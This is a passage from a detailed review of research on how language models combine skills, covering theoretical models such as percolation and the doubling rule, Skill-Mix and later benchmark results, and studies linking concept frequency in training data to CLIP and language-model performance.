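Lecture slides by Arora (2024) allow a rough check of the doubling rule. On Skill-Mix, a test of combining randomly chosen skills, models with about 10<sup>10</sup> parameters combined one or two skills, models with about 10<sup>11</sup> combined three, and GPT-4 combined five. These results are close to the rule if GPT-4 has about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, but OpenAI has not published its size.

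The theory drew attention because of the debate over whether language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely repeat their training data. Arora (2023) introduced it with that question in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, and Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) presented it as evidence against the parrot view. The theorem alone can't settle the debate, because it assumes that models do well on new text and that new text is full of new combinations of skills.

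### The giant cluster of skills

Arora and Goyal do not model the learning process. Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, add a learning process to the same kind of graph. In the simplest version, the learner can pick up a new skill from a text only if it already knows all the other skills in that text. It starts with texts that need a single skill, and the skills it learns from them allow it to learn from other texts. Some error-correcting codes recover lost data in the same way, so the mathematics for analyzing this process already exists.

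The learner has a sharp threshold in the number of texts per skill. The threshold is about 1 when texts contain three skills on average, about 1.5 with four, and about 2.5 with five. Below it, the learner gets stuck because too few texts contain exactly one unknown skill. Above it, each newly learned skill makes others learnable, and the process cascades. More skills per text make learning harder in this model but strengthen Arora and Goyal's guarantee. The two results are compatible because Arora and Goyal take the loss as given, while Liao and colleagues calculate how much text a learner needs.

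Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use this learning process to derive a threshold for combining skills. Their learner acquires concepts from text and then skills from concepts. The skills form levels, with advanced skills depending on more basic ones. Two skills at the same level become linked once they have occurred together in enough different ways. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model that can combine A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. A model can therefore do a task if paths connect all the skills the task needs, which is always true when those skills all lie in the giant cluster.

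If the giant cluster contains a share g of the skills, accuracy on a task with m skills is at least g<sup>m</sup>. The share satisfies g = 1 − e<sup>−dg</sup>, where d is the average number of links per skill. Solving this equation gives the following values.

| Links per skill | Share of skills in the giant cluster | Minimum accuracy, 2 skills | Minimum accuracy, 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
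| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 90% |

The threshold is one link per skill, however many skills a task needs, but accuracy stays near zero for longer past the threshold on tasks that need more skills. Nayak and Varshney's plot of accuracy against model size looks almost like a step. Much of this sharpness comes from their rule for counting links. When the typical number of joint occurrences passes the required minimum, nearly all pairs of skills become linked within a narrow range of model sizes.

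Accuracy rises more smoothly with model size when a task's questions draw on skills at different levels, because it is then a weighted average of many steps at different model sizes. In Nayak and Varshney's example with 100 skill levels, accuracy rises smoothly when most questions need skills near the middle level. It rises in three stages, with plateaus in between, when the questions are clustered around three levels.

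Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may mean another rise is coming. It may equally mean that the model has reached its limit, and the accuracy curve can't show which. They chose the numbers in these examples for illustration rather than estimating them from a language model.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly on how much scaling it takes to go from small skill combinations to large ones. In Nayak and Varshney's percolation model, the guaranteed accuracy reaches 50 per cent at 1.7 links per skill for two-skill tasks and at 2.7 for eight-skill tasks. If links accumulate in proportion to the training text, the second point takes about 1.6 times as much text as the first. By Arora and Goyal's rule, the same progress takes a hundred times as many parameters and a hundred times as many tokens. The percolation model therefore predicts that combinations of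 many sizes arrive almost together, whereas Arora and Goyal predict that larger combinations follow gradually, while single skills are still improving.

A family of models of increasing size could test both theories. Arora and Goyal present their doubling rule as a lower bound on gains, so a joint jump would not refute it. Slow, steady growth in the size of combinations would count against percolation, and growth below that bound would count against both.

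Nayak and Varshney object that Arora and Goyal's account has no phase transition and that it assumes a scaling law instead of deriving one. Arora and Goyal acknowledge both points. They describe gradual improvement as the normal case, and they rely on scaling laws because a mathematical analysis of training seems too difficult. Nayak and Varshney also object that Liao and colleagues' threshold, which is in texts per skill, does not match Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, which concerns model size.

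Nayak and Varshney also respond to the claim that emergence is an illusion created by scoring. They accept that the choice of score affects the curve, but argue that the underlying ability to combine skills does change abruptly. Their evidence is the graph model, since they don't measure how connected the skills of an actual language model are.

### Random mixing and real text

Arora and Goyal defend the assumption that skills mix randomly with Winograd's sentence about demonstrators who were refused a permit. Working out who "they" are in that sentence takes some understanding of causes, permits and demonstrations, while another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would require different knowledge. The argument is convincing for very general skills, but specialized skills combine less randomly. Texts that need integration, for example, usually need algebra too and seldom need knowledge of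 pastry. None of these papers measures how skills mix in a real corpus.

Arora and Goyal's guarantee would be weaker without the assumption of random mixing. Suppose text consists of 20 equally large topics with no skills in common. A model that makes errors on 5 per cent of text pieces could fail completely on one topic and so lack 5 per cent of all skills. With random mixing and 8 skills per piece, the theorem allows at most about 1.2 per cent of skills to fail completely. Arora and Goyal extend the theory to skills of unequal frequency and to separate clusters of text, such as finance or science, but the mixing must still be random within each cluster. The theorem also does not cover skill combinations that no text piece contains, such as integration with pastry, which would best show whether a model can combine skills freely.

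Uneven frequencies also matter for percolation, because the general threshold that Lubana and colleagues derive falls as the number of links per node becomes more uneven. If a tenth of the entities and a tenth of the properties are ten times as common as the rest, a giant cluster needs about a third as many links as it would if all were equally common. With frequencies as uneven as those in Zipf's law, the threshold shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. A giant cluster would then form around the most common concepts almost immediately, and rarer ones would join it little by little. If links between concepts in natural text are this uneven, the transition should be much more gradual than in the toy language.

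Classes also overlap in natural text, whereas no sentence in the toy language joins an entity to a property of another class. In English, telephones die and lawyers ring their clients, so some path connects nearly everything, and a path no longer shows that a combination makes sense. A learner would have to notice that links are dense within groups and sparse between them. In an earlier version of their paper, Lubana and colleagues note that the threshold for detecting such groups scales in the same way as the percolation threshold, so the √(EK) rule might still hold. Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, goes further by modelling the data itself as a percolating lattice, though there too the agreement with findings from real networks is qualitative.

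Nayak and Varshney's transitivity assumption has a counterexample in toy models. Sethi and colleagues trained image generators on enough pairs of shape and number for paths to connect nearly every shape to every number, but the generators mostly failed on new pairs.

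## Asking language models to combine randomly chosen skills

Arora and Goyal's theory implies that a large enough language model can combine skills in ways that don't appear in its training text. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested this on real models by drawing a few skills at random from a long list and having a model write a short text that uses all of them. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of skills that training text should contain only some of the combinations.

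### The procedure

The list has 101 language skills from textbooks and Wikipedia. They include literary devices such as metaphor, forms of argument such as modus ponens ("If P then Q. P. Hence Q"), fallacies such as the red herring, and everyday reasoning about objects and other people's minds. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it almost certainly appears in a large language model's training data. Yu and colleagues left out skills that appear in nearly any text and skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony. A second list has 100 topics, including sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. Yu and colleagues chose topics whose names make up about one in a million words in Google's collection of books.

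For each question, the tester draws k skills and one topic. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill and must write a text on the topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. It can then revise its answer.

In one draw, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, folk physics, self-serving bias and statistical syllogism (an inference from what is mostly true to a particular case). GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a duellist's boast. The duellist claims that victory in "this dance with steel" (metaphor) is as certain as an object falling to the ground (folk physics). The duellist also claims to be nimble, like most duellists of such renown (statistical syllogism), and says that only uneven ground could cause a loss (self-serving bias). The text was one sentence too long, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to recheck it. Yu and colleagues tried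 six four-skill questions themselves and averaged more than seven minutes on each.

A language model grades the texts, and the researchers check some of the grades by hand. A text earns a point for each required skill it uses, plus one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. In a text about sewing, GPT-4 was supposed to use modus ponens but wrote only the "if P then Q" part, so the grader gave no point for that skill.

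Each model wrote three texts for every draw. The main score is the share of draws for which at least one of the three earned full marks.

### Scores from 2023

The table gives these scores in per cent, and GPT-4 did the grading. LLaMA-2 is a family of open models from Meta. The strict version gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name, and leaves out draws that include any of the 17 most common skills. A dash means Yu and colleagues stopped testing because the model had already scored close to zero.

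| Model | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

These models are all long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Larger LLaMA-2 models did better on pairs of skills. Size matters less across model families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, scored 27 per cent on pairs, about the same as the largest LLaMA-2.

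GPT-4's scores fall faster than the product rule predicts. Its score of 94 per cent on pairs implies about 97 per cent per skill, which would give 86 per cent for five skills, but it scored 36 per cent. Fitting more skills into one sensible text seems to add difficulty beyond that of the individual skills. The length limit probably doesn't explain the gap, because it rises from one sentence for two skills to four sentences for five.

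### Whether the combinations were new

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 can't have copied all of its correct answers, because it can produce more combinations than its training text contained. As an illustration, they use a hypothetical list of 1,000 skills, which has more than a trillion subsets of five. The real list has 84 skills after the 17 common ones are removed. That gives about 31 million subsets of five, or 3.1 billion combinations when each is paired with each of the 100 topics.

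OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, as a substitute. They estimated that it has at most 50 billion sentences. They then had GPT-4 judge thousands of random three-sentence passages for the presence of a skill or topic. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that an average skill from the shortened list occurs in at most 1.44 per cent of passages, and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages containing a particular combination of five skills and a topic is at most

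0.0144<sup>5</sup> × 0.0022 × 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.07

The corpus can therefore contain at most about 7 per cent of the combinations, or 210 million. GPT-4's strict score of 12 per cent corresponds to about 370 million combinations. By this estimate, at least 43 per cent of the combinations that GPT-4 can produce are new. Yu and colleagues claim that at least a third are new.

The claim requires a score of at least 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 12 per cent, but on very few texts. Yu and colleagues seem to have calculated the strict scores from their original 100 draws. Only about 39 in 100 random draws of five skills contain no common skills, so 12 per cent means about five successes.

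GPT-4 may also have trained on more text than RedPajama contains. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training corpus of 2 trillion tokens would contain 11 per cent of the combinations. That is almost as high as GPT-4's score, so there is almost no guarantee that any of its combinations were new.

The frequency estimates are another weak point, because the formula raises the skill frequency to the fifth power. If the true frequency is 20 per cent higher than the estimate, the corpus contains 2.5 times as many matches as estimated. The estimates also come from three-sentence passages, although an answer with five skills can have four sentences. If frequencies grow in proportion to passage length, the corpus could contain 38 per cent of the combinations, which is more than GPT-4 can produce.

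Skills may also occur together more often than chance would predict. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, because checking larger groups takes too much computation.

The case is stronger for six skills. The same formula gives 0.1 per cent, against a strict score of 8 per cent, so nearly all of GPT-4's successful combinations would be new. The claim that a third are new would still hold with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens or after a correction for the longer answers, but not with both. However, that 8 per cent comes from only two or three successful draws.

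The calculation counts a combination as seen if even one passage in the corpus contains it. This assumption favors the view that GPT-4 copies, because a model is unlikely to remember most passages that it was trained on only once. So GPT-4 probably did write new combinations, although the numbers for five skills don't prove it.

The argument required removing the common skills, because training text would contain many more of the combinations that include them. Removing them also lowered GPT-4's score on combinations of five skills from 24 to 12 per cent, while its scores on two to four skills rose slightly. Much of GPT-4's success with large combinations may therefore have depended on skills that are easy to include in any text.

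### Graders and side-by-side skills

Scores depend heavily on the grader. On pairs of skills, the largest LLaMA-2 model scored 28 per cent when GPT-4 graded it and 90 per cent when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 more reliable in spot checks, but also noticed that GPT-4 had a smaller bias towards models in its own family.

Human grading was inconclusive. Five language researchers graded five of GPT-4's four-skill texts, and on a typical point they disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average. They were stricter than the model graders about whether a text made sense. The models awarded that point more than 90 per cent of the time, so loosely connected clauses could still earn full marks.

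Such strings are plausible because the test doesn't require one skill to operate on the result of another. In the duelling text, each skill occupies its own phrase, and removing the metaphor would leave the syllogism intact. The length limit is the main pressure to integrate the skills, because it forces at least two of them into the same sentence.

Skill-Mix is therefore more like drawing a small blue circle, which combines separate attributes, than like chaining functions. In the toy experiments of Ramesh and colleagues, transformers combined operations more easily when the operations acted on separate features of a string. A high Skill-Mix score is evidence that a model can do this easier kind of composition, but it is little evidence that the model can do tasks where each step uses the output of the previous one.

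### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao and colleagues asked whether models can learn to combine skills from examples. They split the skills by category into 53 training skills, all literary or rhetorical, and 48 held-out skills, such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept only those with full marks, which left 4,077 texts showing one skill, 6,277 showing two and 3,603 showing three. They used these texts to fine-tune two small open models, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion.

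The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, so the models were trained on each one. The texts with two or three skills used only training skills. The table shows the percentage of full marks on held-out skills and new topics.

| Model and fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, none | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2, one skill | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2, one or two skills | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
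| LLaMA-2, one to three skills | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral, none | 85 | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral, one skill | 97 | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral, one or two skills | 97 | 85 | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| Mistral, one to three skills | 97 | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Training on single skills made LLaMA-2 much better at each skill but barely helped it combine three. The model scored 87 per cent on single skills, so the product rule predicts 66 per cent for three, but it scored 5 per cent. Scoring the best of three attempts inflates that prediction, but even if the attempts are independent, the rule still predicts about 32 per cent. On the literary and rhetorical skills, the same model scored 87 per cent with one skill, 15 per cent with two and zero with three.

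Adding texts that combined two or three skills to the fine-tuning data raised LLaMA-2's score on combining three held-out skills from 5 to 37 per cent, although none of those texts combined the held-out skills. This is the best evidence that combining is partly a skill of its own, which Zhao and colleagues call a "meta-skill". The results on the training skills are weaker evidence because those skills form only 1,378 pairs, and the 6,277 two-skill texts probably included nearly all of them.

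Ramesh and colleagues found a similar result in toy models. Their transformers also needed examples of combining, and then generalized to new combinations. Unlike these transformers, language models can already combine skills to some extent before fine-tuning. Mistral gained more than LLaMA-2 from single-skill texts, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mistral was already better at combining skills.

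The models also improved at combining four and five skills after training on texts that combined at most three. Zhao and colleagues say this goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which limits the number of skills a model can combine to the number in its training texts. But pretraining probably included texts with more than three skills, so the limit may not apply.

LLaMA-2 also improved more when its training texts combined more skills. When asked to combine four skills from the full list, it scored 11 per cent after training on 8,000 texts that included some with three skills, but 1 per cent after training on about 10,000 texts with only one or two. Arora and Goyal had inferred a similar advantage for complex text in pretraining.

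GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured text in its own style. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. For combinations of three skills from the full list, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2's score from 2 to 33 per cent when GPT-4 graded and from 7 to 57 per cent when Claude did. The improvement holds under both graders, but its size is uncertain.

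The models may also have learned something narrower than a general ability to combine skills. They learned the format of the questions from the single-skill texts, but only the texts that combined skills showed how to fit several into a few sentences. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that all the skills are closely related, and they lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

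Their result also makes high Skill-Mix scores harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on fewer than 14,000 synthetic texts greatly raised a small model's score, so if a company doesn't disclose its fine-tuning data, outsiders can't tell whether a high score comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning on similar exercises.

### Skills learned separately

Nobody appears to have published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2026. Later runs have used open models, such as the 132-billion-parameter DBRX in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024). In the most recent run, which was small, *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) used part of the test to study how to add skills to a trained model.

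They took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that was poor at modus ponens and statistical syllogism. Without changing its weights, they trained a block of 20 artificial tokens for each skill, to replace the skill's name in the prompt. Neither block's training data included the other skill. With both blocks in the prompt, the model did well on a set of 50 questions that required both skills, as graded by GPT-5.

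In a companion experiment, Berthon and colleagues had a small model perform operations on strings of digits. They trained a block for inverted polarity, which replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, and tested it in combination with an operation missing from its training data. Accuracy averaged 36 per cent when the block had trained on inverted polarity alone, and 85 per cent when it had trained on combinations of up to three operations. As in Zhao and colleagues' study, training on combinations made a skill easier to combine with new ones.

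*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports much less success with similar, separately trained blocks on seven small models. On average, the models combined two new skills correctly at most 7.6 per cent of the time in a single call. When a second call applied the second skill to the output of the first, accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent. The study also repeated Berthon and colleagues' digit experiment. Accuracy was about 13 per cent with the skills in one order and between 44 and 90 per cent in the other, a difference that averaging over both orders hides.

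In a further experiment, researchers trained skill blocks alongside particular partner blocks. The combinations reached a median accuracy of 98 per cent on one model and 95 per cent on another. The researchers then replaced the partners with blocks that performed the same operations but came from separate training runs. Accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent, although every block still worked by itself. The blocks had learned to work with their particular partners rather than with any block that performed the same operation.

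These blocks were added to a frozen model, so they may behave differently from skills learned in pretraining. But they show that a model can perform two skills well and still have no general way to combine them. Okawa and colleagues' formula does not account for this possibility.

### Many instructions at once

Prompts with many instructions test a similar ability in newer models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the rate of meeting every constraint falls multiplicatively as constraints are added, becoming unreliable beyond five or six. The paper calls this a phase transition, but a multiplicative decline can happen without a sudden change in the model. If a model meets each constraint 90 per cent of the time, the product rule gives a success rate of 59 per cent for five constraints and 53 per cent for six.

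Stronger models' scores fall less as the number of constraints grows. In *LIFT* (2026), each step up in the number of constraints per document section lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 1.5 per cent and that of the much smaller GPT-5 nano by 5.5 per cent. The score of the Chinese model Kimi K3 barely fell.

Instructions can also interfere with one another, which would break the product rule. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a prompt with eight instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the instruction to write its output in JSON, a data format, and thereby violated four others. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) argues that the number of requirements is a poor measure of load because requirements differ in difficulty and, when they all apply to one text, each new one narrows the ways of meeting the others. The same objection applies to k in Skill-Mix, since adding a fifth skill changes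 the writing task as well as lengthening the list.

### Switching skills within a task

The most direct recent test on leading models is Skill²-Bench, from *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 558 skills in nine domains, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps. Consecutive steps come from different domains, and each step after the first depends on the previous answer. For example, a model might derive a number and then use it to plan a schedule.

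To measure how hard it is to switch from skill a to skill b, He and colleagues define skill entropy. Let A(a) and A(b) be a reference model's accuracy on each skill separately, and A(a, b) its average accuracy per step when b follows a:

SkE(a, b) = (½(A(a) + A(b)) + 0.1) / (A(a, b) + 0.1)

A value near 1 means that switching between the skills barely lowers accuracy. If the reference model gets 80 per cent on each skill separately but 60 per cent on the two-step task, the value is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The order of the skills affects the value, and the hardest switch between domains was from planning to information extraction. Skill entropy has no direct connection to entropy in information theory.

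He et al. tested eight commercial models on 300 tasks. The table shows the models' average per-step accuracy (%) in five domains when they used one skill at a time and when the same skills appeared in mixed tasks.

| Model | One skill | Mixed task | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.1 | 45.6 | 6.5 |
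| o4-mini | 59.1 | 52.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 52.4 | 43.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9 | 19.9 | 10.0 |

All twelve models lost points, and the strongest lost the least. Four open models lost between 7.2 and 12.6 points. Newer models have since outperformed all twelve.

These figures are averages over steps, so the effect on whole tasks is larger. If steps succeed independently, a fall in per-step accuracy from 75.0 to 70.7 per cent lowers the chance of getting five steps right from 24 to 18 per cent.

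The models' most common error was reusing the skill and answer format from the previous step. In one example, a small model had to invent a theme in a long passage after a geometry problem, but it gave a short number instead. Among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill roughly halved accuracy on that step. Toy models of composition usually don't have this problem, because the prompt states which functions to apply.

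Other causes may contribute to the loss. A mistake in one step can spoil the next, and a language model rewrote the questions to fit a common story, which may have made some of them harder. Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the reference model, as a judge of open-ended answers and as a test subject, so its results are weak evidence that skill entropy measures difficulty in general. The other models provide better evidence, since most of them also did worse on tasks with high skill entropy, although GPT-5.4-mini did not.

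Training reduced the problem here too. Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, with rewards for correct answers, raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 34.4 to 58.8 per cent. Adding a reward for planning a sequence of skills in which the switches were about as difficult as those in the correct sequence raised it to 68.4 per cent.

Two other studies find that models can know individual skills and still fail to combine them. *STaD* (2026) helps models with the earlier steps of a problem and concludes that failures often come from interactions between skills rather than from a weak skill. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues put examples of simple tasks in the prompts of open models. The examples sometimes made the models worse at the composite task, because the models had trouble recognizing which skills to use and how to assemble them.

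### From test scores to claims about training

These tests support the claim that language models combine skills in new ways. Zhao and colleagues' results on held-out skills give the clearest support. The tests also count against the simple rule that a model's score on combined skills equals the product of its scores on the single skills. Combined scores often fall below that product, and the gap shrinks when models are trained to combine skills.

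Nobody has a complete list of the skills that a question needs, so it is hard to determine how far the product rule fails. In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 9,523 benchmark questions with skills, and human annotators rejected about one in six of the labels they checked. The researchers then estimated the abilities of 3,811 models on 100 skills and used these to predict answers to new questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the method gave the correct one a higher chance of being right 72 per cent of the time. A rival method that did not use named skills reached 75 per cent. Known skills help to predict success, but they leave much of it unexplained.

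These results don't show when a model learned to combine skills, or whether it did so suddenly. A model that gained the ability within a thousand training steps could finish with the same score as one that gained it gradually. Comparing the three LLaMA-2 models doesn't help much, because they differ in size and each was tested only after training.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to observing the change, since they controlled the fine-tuning data and knew which combinations it left out. But they reported results only from the end of fine-tuning, after 4,000 steps. Testing intermediate checkpoints would have shown whether the models learned to combine three skills before four, and how abruptly each ability appeared. Even then, fine-tuning might only have drawn out an ability that the models had acquired during pretraining.

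## Predicting performance from how often concepts occur in training data

Researchers can't control how often each concept appears in text and pictures from the web, but they can count the examples afterwards if a model's developer has released its training data. These counts let them test two predictions from toy models on large models. The first is that combinations of concepts are harder when they are further from the training data. Researchers can use co-occurrence, or how often two concepts appear in the same example, as a proxy for this distance. The second is that a model needs a critical number of examples of a concept to learn it, as Okawa and colleagues' image generator did before it learned to change shapes.

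### How to count a concept

Counting how often a fact occurs is harder than counting a word or a number, which a simple search can do. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents relevant to trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, a document was treated as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. Software matched the names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries, so that different names for one person were counted together. The researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions and found that a third contained the answer, 27 per cent contained something relevant, and 40 per cent were no help, so the counts are rough estimates.

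Captions often leave out what a picture shows, so counting how often a concept occurs in captioned pictures requires searching both the captions and the pictures. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched the captions for each concept on their list, used an image-tagging model to look for it in the pictures, and counted only the examples in which both searches found it. In 5 to 36 per cent of the examples, depending on the dataset, the picture and its caption shared none of the listed concepts.

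### Exponentially more examples for linear gains

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted them in five datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures each. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models trained on these datasets. Of the models, 24 were image generators and 10 were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and learns to give similar lists to a picture and its caption. It can name the object in a new picture by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a goldfish", fits best.

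Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency in the training data. For example, if increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 adds ten points of accuracy, increasing them to 10,000 adds another ten, and increasing them to 100,000 adds ten more. The pattern held for naming objects, matching pictures with captions and generating images.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models did better on common concepts only because the training data contained near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a dataset of 200 million and repeated the analysis on models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell considerably, but the straight-line trend remained. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions, which were designed to have a different mix of concepts.

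The trend compares different concepts in finished models, so even with these checks, rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. The wormsnake, for example, is one of the rarest concepts on the list, but it also looks much like other small snakes. The trend covers only single concepts, so it also doesn't show whether a model can combine them.

### Unseen pairs of objects

Models would need far more data if they had to learn every combination of concepts separately, because most combinations are rare. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP can instead combine objects that it has learned separately. They selected captioned photographs from two standard collections, choosing examples whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data but never all together.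 The model had to match a caption to its photograph, or a photograph to its caption, and succeeded if the correct match was among its top ten choices.

The 11 models they tested found photographs about as well for unseen combinations of objects as for seen ones, and were only slightly worse at finding captions for the unseen combinations. The researchers could also predict success on unseen combinations from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. For example, frequencies of 100 and 1,000,000 have a geometric mean of 10,000.

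Wiedemer and colleagues chose this measure because of the product rule, for which they cite Okawa and colleagues. Their study is therefore close to a direct test of the rule on real photographs, but other rules would also fit the results. Suppose a model succeeds 60 per cent of the time on objects with 1,000 examples, 75 per cent with 10,000 and 90 per cent with 100,000. The table compares two pairs of objects whose example counts have the same geometric mean.

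| Rule for the pair | Both objects have 10,000 examples | One has 1,000, the other 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two success rates | 56% | 54% |
| Average of the two | 75% | 75% |
| Lower of the two | 75% | 60% |

The geometric mean predicts performance well under either the product or the average, so its success doesn't favor either rule. Its success also gives only weak support to Wiedemer and colleagues' conclusion that the rarer object is the bottleneck, since under a strict bottleneck rule the two pairs should differ. Measuring success on the single objects would distinguish the product from the average, because the two rules predict very different levels.

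### Rarely paired objects

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, came to a less favourable conclusion. They wanted to know whether an unusual companion makes an object harder to recognize, however common the object is. Common words appear together often just because they are common, so the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for this:

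PMI(a, b) = ln( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose a dataset has a million captions, with "broom" in 1,000 of them and "bucket" in 2,000. If the words were independent, about two captions would contain both. If 200 do, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is ln 100, or about 4.6. Now suppose "muffin" is as common as "bucket", appearing in 2,000 captions, but only one of them also contains "broom". The ratio is then 0.5 and the PMI is about −0.7.

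Qu and Xie calculated PMI from the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned pictures. They used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs, each combining a second thing with an object from ImageNet, a standard list of 1,000 categories. They then tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object. CLIP was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest PMI than on the 5 per cent with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but this must describe averages over groups of pictures, because a 14-point difference leaves most individual successes and failures unexplained.

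Larger models barely narrowed the gap, which was 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 in the largest. The effect also appeared in real photographs when the researchers pasted in a small picture of another object, though the correlation was weaker (0.75) and the gap was 10 points. Further training on such edited photographs reduced that gap to 1 point but made little difference on the generated pictures. The models had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

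### Whether the two studies disagree

The results conflict partly because the studies define unfamiliar combinations differently. Wiedemer and colleagues compare combinations that never occurred with combinations that occurred at least once. In a dataset of 400 million captions, two objects that each appear in 10,000 captions would be expected to appear together in only 0.25 captions by chance, so never finding them together is almost no evidence that they don't go together. Two objects with 100,000 captions each would be expected to share 25, so never finding them together would be meaningful evidence. Many of the unseen combinations may therefore be ordinary pairs of uncommon objects, while Qu and Xie's lowest group consists of pairs that occur together unusually rarely given how often each concept occurs.

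The tasks also differ. When a model searches for a photograph of a dog and a frisbee, both objects help it find the photograph, which only has to be among the model's ten choices. A model could often succeed by recognizing just one of the objects. In Qu and Xie's test, an unusual second object distracts the model, but a familiar one helps it, since a bucket makes a broom more likely. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from familiar objects helping the model rather than unusual ones distracting it. The image generator may also draw unusual pairs less well, although the experiment with real photographs suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

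These differences could explain most of the disagreement. The frequencies of individual concepts can predict much of a model's success on new combinations, while the pairing has a smaller effect of its own. That effect counts against a strict product rule, in which a model recognizes each object equally well whatever is beside it. It also supports the prediction that combinations far from the training data are harder, at least for models that have finished training. Analyzing the same pictures with both measures would show how much each contributes.

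### Recalling facts

In language models, the effect of co-occurrence is clearest for facts, because a fact links two things. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents in its training data, and over 55 per cent of those with about 10,000. When the name in a question and the name in its answer rarely appeared together, how often either name appeared no longer predicted accuracy.

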